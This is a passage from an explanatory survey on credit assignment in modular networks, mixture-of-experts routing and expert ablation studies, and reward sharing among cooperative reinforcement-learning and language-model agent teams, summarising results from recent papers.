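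Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, fail this test. They adjust the probabilities of actions, which must add up to 100%, so every update calculation includes the same total. Other methods update each decision from its immediate reward and the value of the next state. Some of these pass, provided that the parts share no weights and the sequence of decisions contains no loops. The two outputs that must total 10 would fail, because both updates use the same overall error.

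Chang and colleagues tested the idea on tasks that required three decisions. After training, they altered the task so that only one decision had to change. When that was the last decision, a modular algorithm that met the criterion adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action also adapted more slowly than the modular algorithm. The shared updates had disturbed the first two decisions, which were already correct, and the network had to relearn them.

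The results were more mixed in a second experiment, where the algorithms were trained on one task, then another, then the first again. The modular algorithm relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. Separate weights were apparently enough to prevent forgetting here, even without independent updates.

The criterion also doesn't test whether a module does its assigned job, since a module can learn independently of the others but from the wrong targets. Independence holds only within a single update, and over many updates the modules adapt to one another's behaviour, as Chang and colleagues expect of any system whose parts learn to work together.

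## Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Developers of mixture-of-experts models usually don't assign roles to the experts. Any division of labour emerges as training adjusts the experts and the router together. Researchers who want to interpret such a model, or shrink it by deleting experts, often start by examining which tokens the router sends to each expert. They assume that these tokens reveal the expert's role, and that the experts that receive the most tokens matter most.

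### What the layer's output leaves open

The layer's output is the weighted sum introduced earlier, y = Σ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h). To set the weights, the router gives each expert i a score sᵢ(h), usually a linear function of the token's representation h, and picks the experts with the highest scores. Their weights are

gᵢ(h) = exp(sᵢ(h)) / Σ exp(sⱼ(h))

The sum includes only the chosen experts, so their weights add up to 1. Some models instead compute the weights over all experts before choosing. If a contribution means a term written in the formula, expert i contributes gᵢ(h)Eᵢ(h).

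Renumbering the experts leaves the output unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every score. The addition multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels, so a raw score can't be interpreted without the others. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that, under mild conditions, the router has no other ambiguities in layers that use every expert on every input. The experts must all compute different functions, and no two pairs of experts may have the same difference between their scoring vectors.

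This may seem surprising, since two experts that process the same tokens could compensate for each other. Add d₁(h) to the output of one and d₂(h) to the output of the other. The layer's output stays the same if g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ = 0, or

d₁(h) / d₂(h) = −exp(s₂(h) − s₁(h))

Unrestricted functions could satisfy this equation, but Tran and colleagues consider experts made of ReLU units, which can only compute functions made of linear pieces. The ratio of two such functions can't equal an exponential unless the exponent is constant, so exact cancellation is impossible when the difference between the scores varies.

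Changes to the two experts can still nearly cancel. Suppose u = s₂ − s₁ varies only between −0.1 and 0.1, and let d₁ = −(1 + u) and d₂ = 1. Each expert's output then changes by about 1, but the layer's output changes by less than 0.003. As with highly correlated features, the contributions are identifiable in theory, but separating them would take very precise data. *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues) lists such interactions between router and experts among the long-standing obstacles to estimating these models.

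Choosing only a few experts per token also limits what can be learned about each expert. The layer's output doesn't depend on what an expert would do with tokens it never receives. Tran and colleagues can therefore match experts only on the inputs where the router selects them. If the router never sends legal text to expert 12, the model's behaviour gives no information about how expert 12 would handle it.

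Some models also have shared experts, which process every token. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared experts capture common structure and leave the routed experts to learn local variation. The formula doesn't require this division. Because the routed weights add up to 1, adding any function r(h) to every routed expert and subtracting it from a shared expert leaves the output unchanged. The only limit on r is what each network can compute.

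### Cooperation and competition

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. They had to decide what error the experts should minimize. If t is the target and oᵢ is the output of expert i, two natural choices are

cooperative error = (t − Σ gᵢoᵢ)²

competitive error = Σ gᵢ(t − oᵢ)²

The cooperative error depends only on the experts' combined output, like the joint loss of an ensemble. Each expert learns to correct the error left by the others, so when one expert changes, the others have to change too.

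The competitive error compares each expert with the target directly, as an ensemble's mean individual loss does. In a mixture of experts, however, the router can also reduce the error by giving more weight to the better expert, so the experts compete for inputs.

Jacobs and colleagues preferred a third version:

−log Σ gᵢ exp(−½(t − oᵢ)²)

One way to train a mixture-of-experts model is to compare each expert's output with the target and give most of the training signal to the expert that is already closest. With a target of 10, outputs of 9 and 13, and equal weights, the closer expert has 98% of the responsibility for the example. That expert improves further on similar inputs, which encourages specialization.

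This version treats each observation as the product of a single expert, picked with probability gᵢ. If two equally likely experts predict 3 and 17, the model puts half the observations near 3 and half near 17, so both predictions can be recovered from the data. The cooperative error is the same for this pair as for two experts that both predict 10, so the data can't be used to tell the pairs apart.

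Mixture-of-experts layers in language models are cooperative in this sense, because the rest of the network receives only the sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Using few experts per token limits how many can compensate for one another. If only one expert is active, no other expert in that layer can compensate for it, although other layers still can.

### When the experts are identifiable

The classical identifiability results concern the probabilistic version, in which one expert generates each observation. Jiang and Tanner gave sufficient conditions in 1999, which Skhosana and Nguyen (2026), in *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts*, restate for a model with M experts:

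- The model is initialized, meaning that the router parameters of one expert are fixed at zero. This removes the common shift.
- The experts are ordered by their parameters, which removes the freedom to renumber them.
- The model is irreducible, so no two experts have the same parameters.
- The experts are non-degenerate, which means that the probability densities of any 2M different experts are linearly independent.

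The 2M comes from comparing two models. If both give the same distribution, subtracting them leaves a weighted sum of up to 2M densities that equals zero. Linear independence allows this only if every expert in one model has an identical expert with the same weight in the other. Bariletto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models*, prove a similar result without fixing the router's parameters, so their result holds only up to the common shift.

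These theorems assume unlimited data. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly experts become recoverable as the data grow. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts' predictions. With n observations, the error in the combined distribution shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), however small Δ is. The bound on the error in the individual experts has an extra factor that grows as Δ shrinks. For eight experts, it is as follows.

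| Arrangement | Extra factor | Effect of halving Δ on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| All eight active, no known grouping | 1/Δ¹⁴ | 16,384 times as large |
| All eight active, in four well-separated pairs | 1/Δ² | 4 times as large |
| Two active for each input | 1/Δ² | 4 times as large |
| One active for each input | None | Unchanged |

So a model can predict very well long before its experts can be recovered. Using fewer experts at once makes them easier to recover because there are fewer overlapping predictions to separate. But the figures are upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues haven't shown that the true errors grow this fast. The last two rows cover each expert only on inputs where it is active, and the third row omits routing regions that occur too rarely.

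The setting of this theory is very different from that of a large language model. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the number of experts and the noise level are known, and that training finds the best possible fit. As He and colleagues point out, large models have far more parameters than the theory covers, the true relationship is typically not a mixture of experts, and joint training is a non-convex problem. The training data also contain the next token rather than the output of any expert layer, so later layers can also compensate for changes in an expert layer's output.

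Tran and colleagues matched the experts of two independently trained models and found that the loss stayed low along the straight line between the models' parameters. This suggests that separate training runs reach related solutions. It is only indirect evidence that the matched experts do the same job, because the loss measures the performance of the whole model.

### Training scores only the chosen route

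A trained router might seem to have compared the experts and picked the best ones for each token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, show that standard training never makes this comparison. If L is the prediction loss, its slope with respect to the score of a chosen expert j is

∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ × ∇L · (Eⱼ(h) − y)

where ∇L is the slope with respect to the layer's output y. For an expert the router didn't choose, the slope is zero.

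Suppose the target is 10, and the two chosen experts return 6 and 12 with equal weights. Their combined output is 9, so training raises the weight of the expert that returned 12. At weights of ⅓ and ⅔, the output is 10. A third expert might have returned 10 on its own, but the layer never ran it on this token.

Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which encourages the router to spread tokens more evenly across the experts. This loss depends only on the router's probabilities and on how many tokens each expert gets, so it doesn't measure which expert would have predicted a particular token better.

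Yoon and colleagues tested how well the router chooses experts, using correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they compared the set of experts the router chose in the final expert layer with 32 alternative sets of the same size. They measured the probability each set gave to the actual next token, and grouped tokens by the average probability under the alternatives.

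| | Confident tokens (above 90%) | Ambiguous tokens (50–90%) | Fragile tokens (up to 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability under the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability under the best of the 33 sets | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| How often the router's choice was best | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On fragile tokens, the router's choice was the best one less often than the 3% expected from a random choice. It was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The router seems to make a middling choice on these tokens, with some alternatives better and others worse.

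The gap of 20 percentage points therefore probably overstates how much a better router could gain. Yoon and colleagues picked the best set using the correct next token, which is not available to any router. Even if the alternatives differed only by luck, the best of 33 would look much better than a typical one.

One partial remedy was to retrain only the final router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B to prefer the alternatives that had done better. This changed less than 0.001% of each model's parameters. Success rates on competition mathematics rose slightly in both models, so some errors came from poor routing. But in the Qwen model, the gap on fragile tokens stayed at about 20 points.

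The final layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE-1B-7B had similar gaps of 12 to 25 points on fragile tokens. The router's choice of experts for these tokens is therefore weak evidence that those experts were especially suitable.

### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removal?

Several methods for shrinking these models delete the experts that score lowest on some routing statistic. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four such statistics predict an expert's contribution, defined as the effect of removing it. The statistics were how often the router picks an expert, its average weight when picked, and the average size and variability of its activations.

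They tested each statistic at five layers in OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. For each combination, they took 200 positions in Wikipedia text and measured how much the loss rose at each position when they removed the active expert with the highest value of the statistic, and when they removed the one with the lowest. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the expert with the highest value would usually raise the loss more.

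None of the 60 combinations met the paper's criterion for a reliable effect, and the direction of the difference varied between layers. As a check, the experts were also ranked by the router's weight for the particular token instead of by an average over many tokens. This worked only at OLMoE's last layer, where the difference was 0.23 standard deviations.

That check is less decisive than Engmann and colleagues suggest. One of the 60 combinations, in Qwen's last layer, had an effect of about 0.22 standard deviations, nearly the same size. They dismissed it as noise because a second statistical test gave it weaker support. Still, the data rule out large effects for all four statistics, and a deletion method would need large effects to find each token's important experts using these statistics.

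The test compares experts on single tokens, whereas deleting an expert affects every token it handles. Suppose expert A handles 20% of tokens and expert B handles 2%, and removing either one raises the loss by the same amount on each token it handles. The test would find no difference between them, but deleting A would do ten times as much damage overall, and the usage rate would correctly identify B as the safer one to delete. Engmann and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that deletion methods fail.

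They base their explanation for the success of those methods on another experiment. They removed up to seven of the eight active experts at one layer of OLMoE at a time, starting with the highest-weighted.

| Layers tested | Experts removed | Average rise in loss (nats) | Approximate fall in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 8 and 9 | 7 of 8 | Less than 0.083 | Less than 8% |
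| 15 (the last) | 2 of 8 | 0.155 | 14% |
| 15 (the last) | 7 of 8 | 0.431 | 35% |

In the early and middle layers, almost any rule for choosing which experts to delete will look good, because almost every choice does little harm. The other layers were intact in each test, so these results don't show that the whole model could lose seven eighths of its experts.

Scale explains only part of the difference between layers. Removing one expert changed the network's running total about 41 times as much at the last layer as at the first, but Qwen's layers showed similar growth without a similar rise in the importance of highly weighted experts.

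### Families of experts in Command A+

Even if single experts are dispensable, groups of them might form modules for particular languages or skills. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) tested this in Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Each of its expert layers has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which process each token.

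The researchers defined six families, each made up of the 16 experts that the router favoured most for one kind of text. They recorded their predictions before removing any experts. A family counted as a module if removing it damaged the model's performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and damaged performance on every other kind at most a third as much. The other kinds were other languages for the language families and other skills for the rest.

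The table shows the results on new text. The strict rule applies the same conditions but takes the uncertainty of each measurement into account.

| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (nats) | Upper range for random experts | Largest rise on other text | Original rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
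| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | Not reported | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family of experts was a robust module. Removing it raised the model's uncertainty about the next Arabic token from about that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 49. A full-precision version of the model gave almost the same result for Arabic.

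The other verdicts were fragile. Spanish passed the original rule by 0.002, and code failed it by 0.009. The Spanish family looked clearly selective on a different set of passages, but removing it also harmed Arabic on Wikipedia text. The Spanish and Arabic families share two experts, which may or may not be the reason.

The results also depended on the metric. When Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct solutions, removing the mathematics family appeared to affect mathematics selectively. When they counted correct answers, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points in mathematics and by 11 on a general reasoning test. Removing the code family made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems but didn't change how many it solved.

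The accuracy tests were small. A 16-point fall on 25 mathematics problems is only four problems, so this contrast needs a larger test. The strict rule also requires strong evidence of selectivity, so a family can fail it because the measurements are imprecise. For mathematics, the best estimate of the largest harm to another skill was less than a quarter of the harm to mathematics.

The researchers may also have missed some modules because of how they defined the families. They appear to have removed the experts with the same 16 numbers at every layer. But the numbering is arbitrary within each layer, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. A family might be more selective if its experts were chosen separately at each layer.

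Salomone and colleagues checked their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier research had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They recovered this pattern by looking at which experts the router uses, so the result supports their map of the routing more than their removal test.

The researchers suggest that Arabic forms a module because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas skills such as mathematics and general reasoning share computations. But Chinese also has a distinctive script, and its family failed. They acknowledge that they can't explain why Arabic is special.

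### Evidence for narrow experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than specializing in broad subjects such as biology.

Part of the study's evidence comes from testing how well a single neuron's activation could detect each of 58 concepts. The best neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than the best ones in ordinary models, especially when the router used a small fraction of the experts. OLMoE also beat an ordinary model from the same family that used seven times as many parameters for each token. However, OLMoE had many more chances to score well, because the comparison took the best result from its 1,024 expert networks, while an ordinary model has only one such network in each layer.

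Next, they used a language model to describe hundreds of experts from the texts that each expert affected most. A second model used each description to tell texts where that expert was active from texts where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert promoted words found in patents, and another completed the rules of role-playing games.

To test whether the descriptions predict what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. One prompt was "We need to address the elephant in the room". The expert under test should add to the score for "room" at the word "the" just before it. They ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct contribution to that score. The tested expert usually ranked first or among the top eight.

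OLMoE uses only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing, so reaching the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert unused 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a router that picked eight of the 64 experts at random. The results are good evidence that the descriptions predict routing, but weaker evidence that they predict an expert's influence.

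Herbst and colleagues also grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted words differed from its layer's average. The differences were largest with 5,000 clusters, which they interpret as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging clusters cannot increase this kind of difference, so finer clusters would tend to give higher values whether or not experts specialize this way.

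In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) intervened directly on experts. Their models had about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert only measured the token's representation along one direction and added a multiple of another direction to it, so the researchers could read off which words the expert promoted.

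The researchers counted about 15% of the experts as clearly promoting a single category of words, such as European capitals or numbers, and another 65% as promoting a moderate mixture. They then blocked one expert for each of four categories, using prompts that called for words in that category.

| Category | Change in probability of its words |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Places | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
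| Linking words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

The last two experts had almost no effect because the router rarely chose them for these prompts. An expert can therefore produce words of a certain category even if the model normally uses other experts for them. Blocking a random expert also had no effect, but this control is weak. The model uses about 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert is almost always idle.

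Steering had larger effects. When the researchers pushed the router towards the expert for time, the probability of time words rose by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, some on unrelated subjects such as recipes. The push also changes how the router scores the other experts in the layer, so the whole effect can't be attributed to one expert.

In the clearest test, changing only the output direction of the expert for places reduced the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and had no effect on control prompts. That expert had a narrow function that the rest of the model didn't fully duplicate.

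### How far the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. If experts have narrow jobs, the experts used for mathematics probably won't all form a separate module, because an expert that closes brackets, for example, may also be useful for code. The results of Herbst and colleagues therefore fit well with the failure of most families in Command A+.

The studies by Herbst and colleagues and by Engmann and colleagues overlap more directly, because both examined OLMoE, including its layer 9. Herbst and colleagues found that experts at that layer had recognizable functions, while Engmann and colleagues found that removing seven of the eight active experts there did little harm on average. Both findings can be true because the first study measured written terms and the second measured the effects of removal, which can be small when components are redundant.

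The texts also differed. Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts to suit each expert, whereas Engmann and colleagues sampled ordinary positions in Wikipedia articles. An average can hide rare but serious failures. If removing experts raised the loss by 4 nats on one token in 50 and did not change it on the rest, the average increase would be only 0.08 nats.

Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on much smaller models with unusually simple experts. They showed that a narrow expert can be necessary for a behaviour, but they don't claim that this holds for models with billions of parameters or with ordinary experts.

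Training settings may explain other differences between models. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. Balancing the experts' workload within each sequence conflicted with specialization, because tokens in one language had to be spread over many experts. Balancing over many sequences allowed the experts to specialize by language while keeping the workload even.

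Even there, sending every token to experts reserved for its language gave the worst predictions. The best predictions came from doing this for about half of the tokens and letting the router assign the rest, such as digits, punctuation and names, which occur in every language.

An experiment on OLMoE could settle much of the remaining uncertainty. Researchers could remove each expert that Herbst and colleagues described, using the prompts written for that expert, and compare the damage with that from removing another active expert with a similar weight on the same token. If removing the described expert did more damage, its description would help predict the effect of removing it as well as its routing. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking their descriptions by ablation.

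## Credit among agents trained on a shared reward

An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer receives an error signal computed for its own output. Agents that exchange text or move around a simulated world often receive only one number for the whole team, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each agent has to learn from it whether its own actions helped.

The simplest solution is to give every agent the team reward. If an agent plays badly while its teammates play well, the reward then reinforces its mistakes. The signal is correct on average over many runs, but it is noisy because it also varies with how the teammates play. If 16 agents each add an independent amount with variance 1 to the reward, its variance is 16, and for any one agent, 15/16 of that comes from the others.

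A shared reward can also teach an agent to stop taking part. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. Their example is a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. The weaker player's shots do worse on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting.

### Difference rewards

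A difference reward compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had acted differently:

Dᵢ = R(a) − R(a, with agent i's action replaced by a default)

Here R(a) is the team reward when the agents take the joint action a. If the default is to do nothing, Dᵢ is a leave-one-out effect. A variant called aristocrat utility replaces the single default with an average over the actions agent i might have chosen.

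The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result therefore ranks the agent's actions exactly as the team reward does, for any fixed behaviour of its teammates. Subtracting any other amount that doesn't depend on agent i's action also preserves this ranking. Many different credit signals thus push an agent in the same direction on average and differ only in how much noise they remove, so successful training can't show which of them measures the agent's contribution.

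Like leave-one-out effects, difference rewards can be zero for every agent when the agents duplicate one another's work, in which case no agent gets credit for the team's success.

Difference rewards also require knowing what the reward would have been if an agent had acted differently. A simulator can compute this, but Sunehag and colleagues note that the method can be impractical outside simulation because it requires knowing the state of the whole system.

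### Splitting the team's value into a sum

Value factorization learns a separate value for each agent from the team reward alone. Let Q be the total future reward that the team can expect after taking a joint action in state s. The method of Sunehag and colleagues approximates it as

Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(s, a₁) + … + Qₙ(s, aₙ)

and trains all the terms jointly. In practice each term sees only its own agent's observations. This is an additive model whose features are the agents' actions. After training, the agents can act separately, because the action with the highest value in each term also gives the highest sum.

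On seven two-player tasks in small grid worlds, factorized agents did much better than agents that each learned directly from the team reward, and better than a single controller for both players. In one task, where the players fetched objects and carried them back to base, each agent's term tended to rise shortly before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the environment rewarded only the team.

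This may well be correct credit in that task, because a single player's action triggers each reward. But the training doesn't require the credit to be correct. Sunehag and colleagues state that they don't constrain an agent's term to be the value of any specific reward.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what the terms converge to in one round of fitting. They make two assumptions. The agents that collect the data must choose their actions independently of one another, with some chance of every action, and each agent's observation must be enough to identify the state. When all agents observe the state directly, the best additive fit is

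Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (average of y when agent i takes aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average of y) + wᵢ(s)

The target y is the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the current model predicts for the next state. The first average is over the other agents' actions, and the second is over all agents' actions. The terms wᵢ(s) can be any numbers that sum to zero across the agents in each state.

Without wᵢ, this formula is the functional ANOVA main effect of agent i's action plus an equal share of the overall average. Dividing the average equally is a convention. If every joint action earns the same reward, this formula gives each agent 1/n of it, while a difference reward gives each agent zero.

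The free terms don't change which action is best for an agent, because wᵢ doesn't depend on that agent's action and so shifts all of its values in a state by the same amount. They don't change the sum either.

Offsets wᵢ that sum to zero across agents can mislead anyone who reads the values as credit. Suppose two agents' chosen actions each have a value of 3. Adding w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −5 changes the values to 8 and −2, so the second agent now seems to reduce the team's reward. Both versions fit the data equally well and lead to the same behaviour. Because wᵢ can vary from state to state, we also can't use the values to tell whether an agent contributes more in one state than in another. Only the differences in value between one agent's actions in the same state are identifiable.

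### A game that additive credit gets wrong

Even those differences can mislead when the agents' actions interact. The table below gives the team reward for a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| A plays 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is 8, when both play 1. Suppose the training data contain all nine combinations equally often. Action 1 then earns A an average of −16/3, or −5.33, and each of the other actions earns −4. The overall average is −40/9, or −4.44. With two agents and w set to zero, the formula subtracts half of that:

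credit for action 1 = −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11

credit for action 2 or 3 = −4 + 2.22 = −1.78

The game is symmetric, so B's credits are the same. Both agents avoid action 1 and the team earns 0.

No choice of w would help, because w moves all three of an agent's credits together. More data wouldn't help either, because the error comes from fitting an additive function to rewards that depend on how the agents' actions interact. In an additive function, the four corners of any rectangle satisfy the test given earlier, but here 8 − (−12) − (−12) + 0 is 32 instead of zero. Action 1 is worth 8 with a partner who also plays 1 and −12 with any other partner, but an additive model has only one number for both cases. It predicts a reward of −6.22 for the best pair of actions.

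That number depends on how the partner behaved in the data. If the partner plays 1 with probability p, action 1 earns 20p − 12 on average and the other actions earn −12p, so action 1 is better whenever p is above 3/8. When both agents play 1 in 90% of the data and split the rest evenly, action 1 gets a credit of 3.84 and the others get −12.96 each. Action 1 has gone from the lowest credit of the three to the highest without any change to the rules of the game.

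Wang and colleagues prove that additive factorization has at least one stable solution that gives the best policy if the training data come from the agents' current behaviour with little random exploration. With uniformly random data, its values can grow without limit in some tasks.

More flexible methods drop the sum and require only that the team's best joint action consist of each agent's best individual action. Wang and colleagues prove that this approach converges to the optimal values in their setting. Two methods of this type clearly outperformed the additive one in tests on nine maps of the video game StarCraft II, where the agents learned from a fixed dataset. But the requirement only weakly constrains each agent's values. Tripling all of one agent's values, for example, doesn't change which of its actions is best. These methods can therefore improve the agents' choices while making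 the separate values even less suitable as credit.

### Checking credit against a known answer

Deshmukh and colleagues study teams whose agents act in a fixed order, as in many language-model pipelines. They define an agent's credit as the expected team reward just after it acts minus the expected reward just before. If the chance of success is 40% before an agent's message and 70% after it, the agent's credit is 0.3.

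These credits depend on the order of the agents. Suppose either of two agents can solve a task, and each succeeds half the time, independently of the other. The chance that the task is solved starts at 75%. If the first agent succeeds, that chance rises to 100%, so the first agent gets a credit of 0.25 and the second gets zero whatever it does. If both agents succeed, reversing their order gives the 0.25 to the other agent.

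Their method estimates these credits by fitting an additive model of the reward to a batch of runs, then sampling what the later agents might have done. It needs no extra reward evaluations, unlike methods that rerun the rest of the pipeline for each alternative action. The additive model has the same problem here as in the payoff game, so the researchers added terms for pairs of agents for an exclusive-or task, where the reward depends on a combination of actions.

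This work stands out because the researchers tested the credit estimates directly, comparing them with exact values in simulated tasks simple enough to calculate those values. With 16 agents, the mean squared error was 30 times lower than for MA-GRPO, a method that gives every agent the team reward. The effect on learning was smaller. With ten agents, the team's regret, or shortfall from the best achievable reward, was 18% lower.

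The results for teams of language models cover only the effect on performance. On science questions, regret during training was 17% lower than with the best competing method of the same type, and on Python programming it was 61% lower than with MA-GRPO. The simulations make it plausible that better credit caused these gains, but "better" here means closer to one chosen definition of credit, which depends on the order of the agents.

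### Removing an agent from a language-model team

*Who Deserves the Reward?* trains a planner and its workers on a mixture of three rewards: the team's accuracy, the validity of each agent's tool calls, and individual credit. The paper calls the individual credit Shapley-based, but its formula for a worker is a single leave-one-out effect:

credit = success of the actual run − success after masking the worker

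Success is 0 or 1, so the credit is −1, 0 or 1. Two workers that duplicate each other's work can both get zero, which true Shapley values would avoid. The masked run also preserves the other agents' interactions, so masking a worker may not remove its finding if another agent has already repeated it.

The planner's credit is calculated from the workers' credits, not by removing the planner. It is proportional to their average, with negative credits counted as zero. A planner whose two workers earn 1 and −1 therefore gets the same credit as one whose workers earn 1 and 0.

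Performance improved despite these approximations. The average score on four question-answering and web-search benchmarks was 32.56, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best competing method. On one of them, MuSiQue, the score was 47.00 without individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. The score without credit is the same as MATPO's, so other differences between the two methods may explain some of the gain.

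The paper also reports that training increased the share of useful workers from 11.03% to 12.96% and reduced the share of harmful ones from 5.48% to 4.40%. This is weak evidence of better teamwork, because the paper identifies useful workers with the same kind of credit that trained the agents. More than 80% of workers count as neither useful nor harmful, and that group can include workers whose good work another agent duplicated.

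*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller version of Shapley credit for successful runs. To find out how a subset of agents would have done, the method would replay the run up to the first turn of a missing agent, then let the remaining agents write new messages. The missing agents would follow a baseline, such as doing nothing or copying an untrained model. The credits add up to the team's score but depend on the baseline. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

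Credit also depends on how the team's result is scored. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) consider agents that pool their claims into one list. If the score counts only the true findings in the list, adding a claim with a 30% chance of being true raises the expected score. Under the F1 score, which also penalizes false claims, a claim helps only if its probability of being true is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 0.8 the threshold is 40%, so an agent that adds the 30% claim lowers the expected score and deserves negative credit.

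### When finer credit doesn't help

*AEL* compared ways of assigning credit in an agent system that manages a small stock portfolio. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, averaged over five random seeds.

| Credit method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.13 |
| Assigned by a language model | 1.49 |
| Combined structural, counterfactual and Shapley credit | 1.04 |

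The paper attributes the result to noise. With only 140 training episodes and volatile markets, a detailed method has many chances to credit the wrong module. The result may also occur because the main configuration keeps the planner and tools fixed and learns only how to use its memory, which leaves little for finer credit to improve.

The differences are also uncertain, because the test period had just 28 episodes. Without its reflection step, in which a language model diagnoses past failures, the system scored 1.68, and the difference from 2.13 was not statistically significant. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that finer credit helps, but it doesn't show that the finer credits were wrong, since an accurate method can still be too noisy to learn from.

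Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, tested whether attributed feedback adds anything that an ordinary learner doesn't already have, using small networks that perform separate jobs in a trading system. In one experiment, they used attributed errors to divide training updates between a network that predicts price movements and one that predicts the results of executing trades. As a control, they computed the same errors directly from the ordinary training labels. Both versions produced identical trained networks in all 24 simulated comparisons and all 12 that used historical data. Neither version reliably beat dividing the updates evenly.

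A second experiment changed what the execution network learned to predict. Under shifting market conditions, the network's average error on the new target fell from 5.29 to 4.40 hundredths of a percent, but the error in the trade outcome calculated from its predictions rose slightly, from 6.20 to 6.43.

The third experiment used a critic, a network that estimates future reward to guide another network's decisions. This critic had four outputs, one for returns and three for penalties on trading volume, risk and falls in value. The researchers trained it either on the total alone or on each output separately. The outputs can compensate for one another, as in a jointly trained ensemble, only when the critic is trained on the total alone.

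Training each output on its own target gave that output a definite meaning but made the system perform worse. When market risk shifted, the portfolio's largest fall in value was greater by about 1.5% of equity, and risk-adjusted returns were lower. The test used simulated markets with two assets, so the result may not carry over to larger systems, but it shows that a system with better-defined components can make worse decisions.

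### Lazy agents

Laziness is easiest to understand when agents act at the same time, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, also found it in a pipeline. There, an agent should have less reason to do nothing, because that leaves its partner with less to work with. They studied ReMA, a method that trains one language model to play two roles: a planner that sets goals and a reasoner that carries out the steps.

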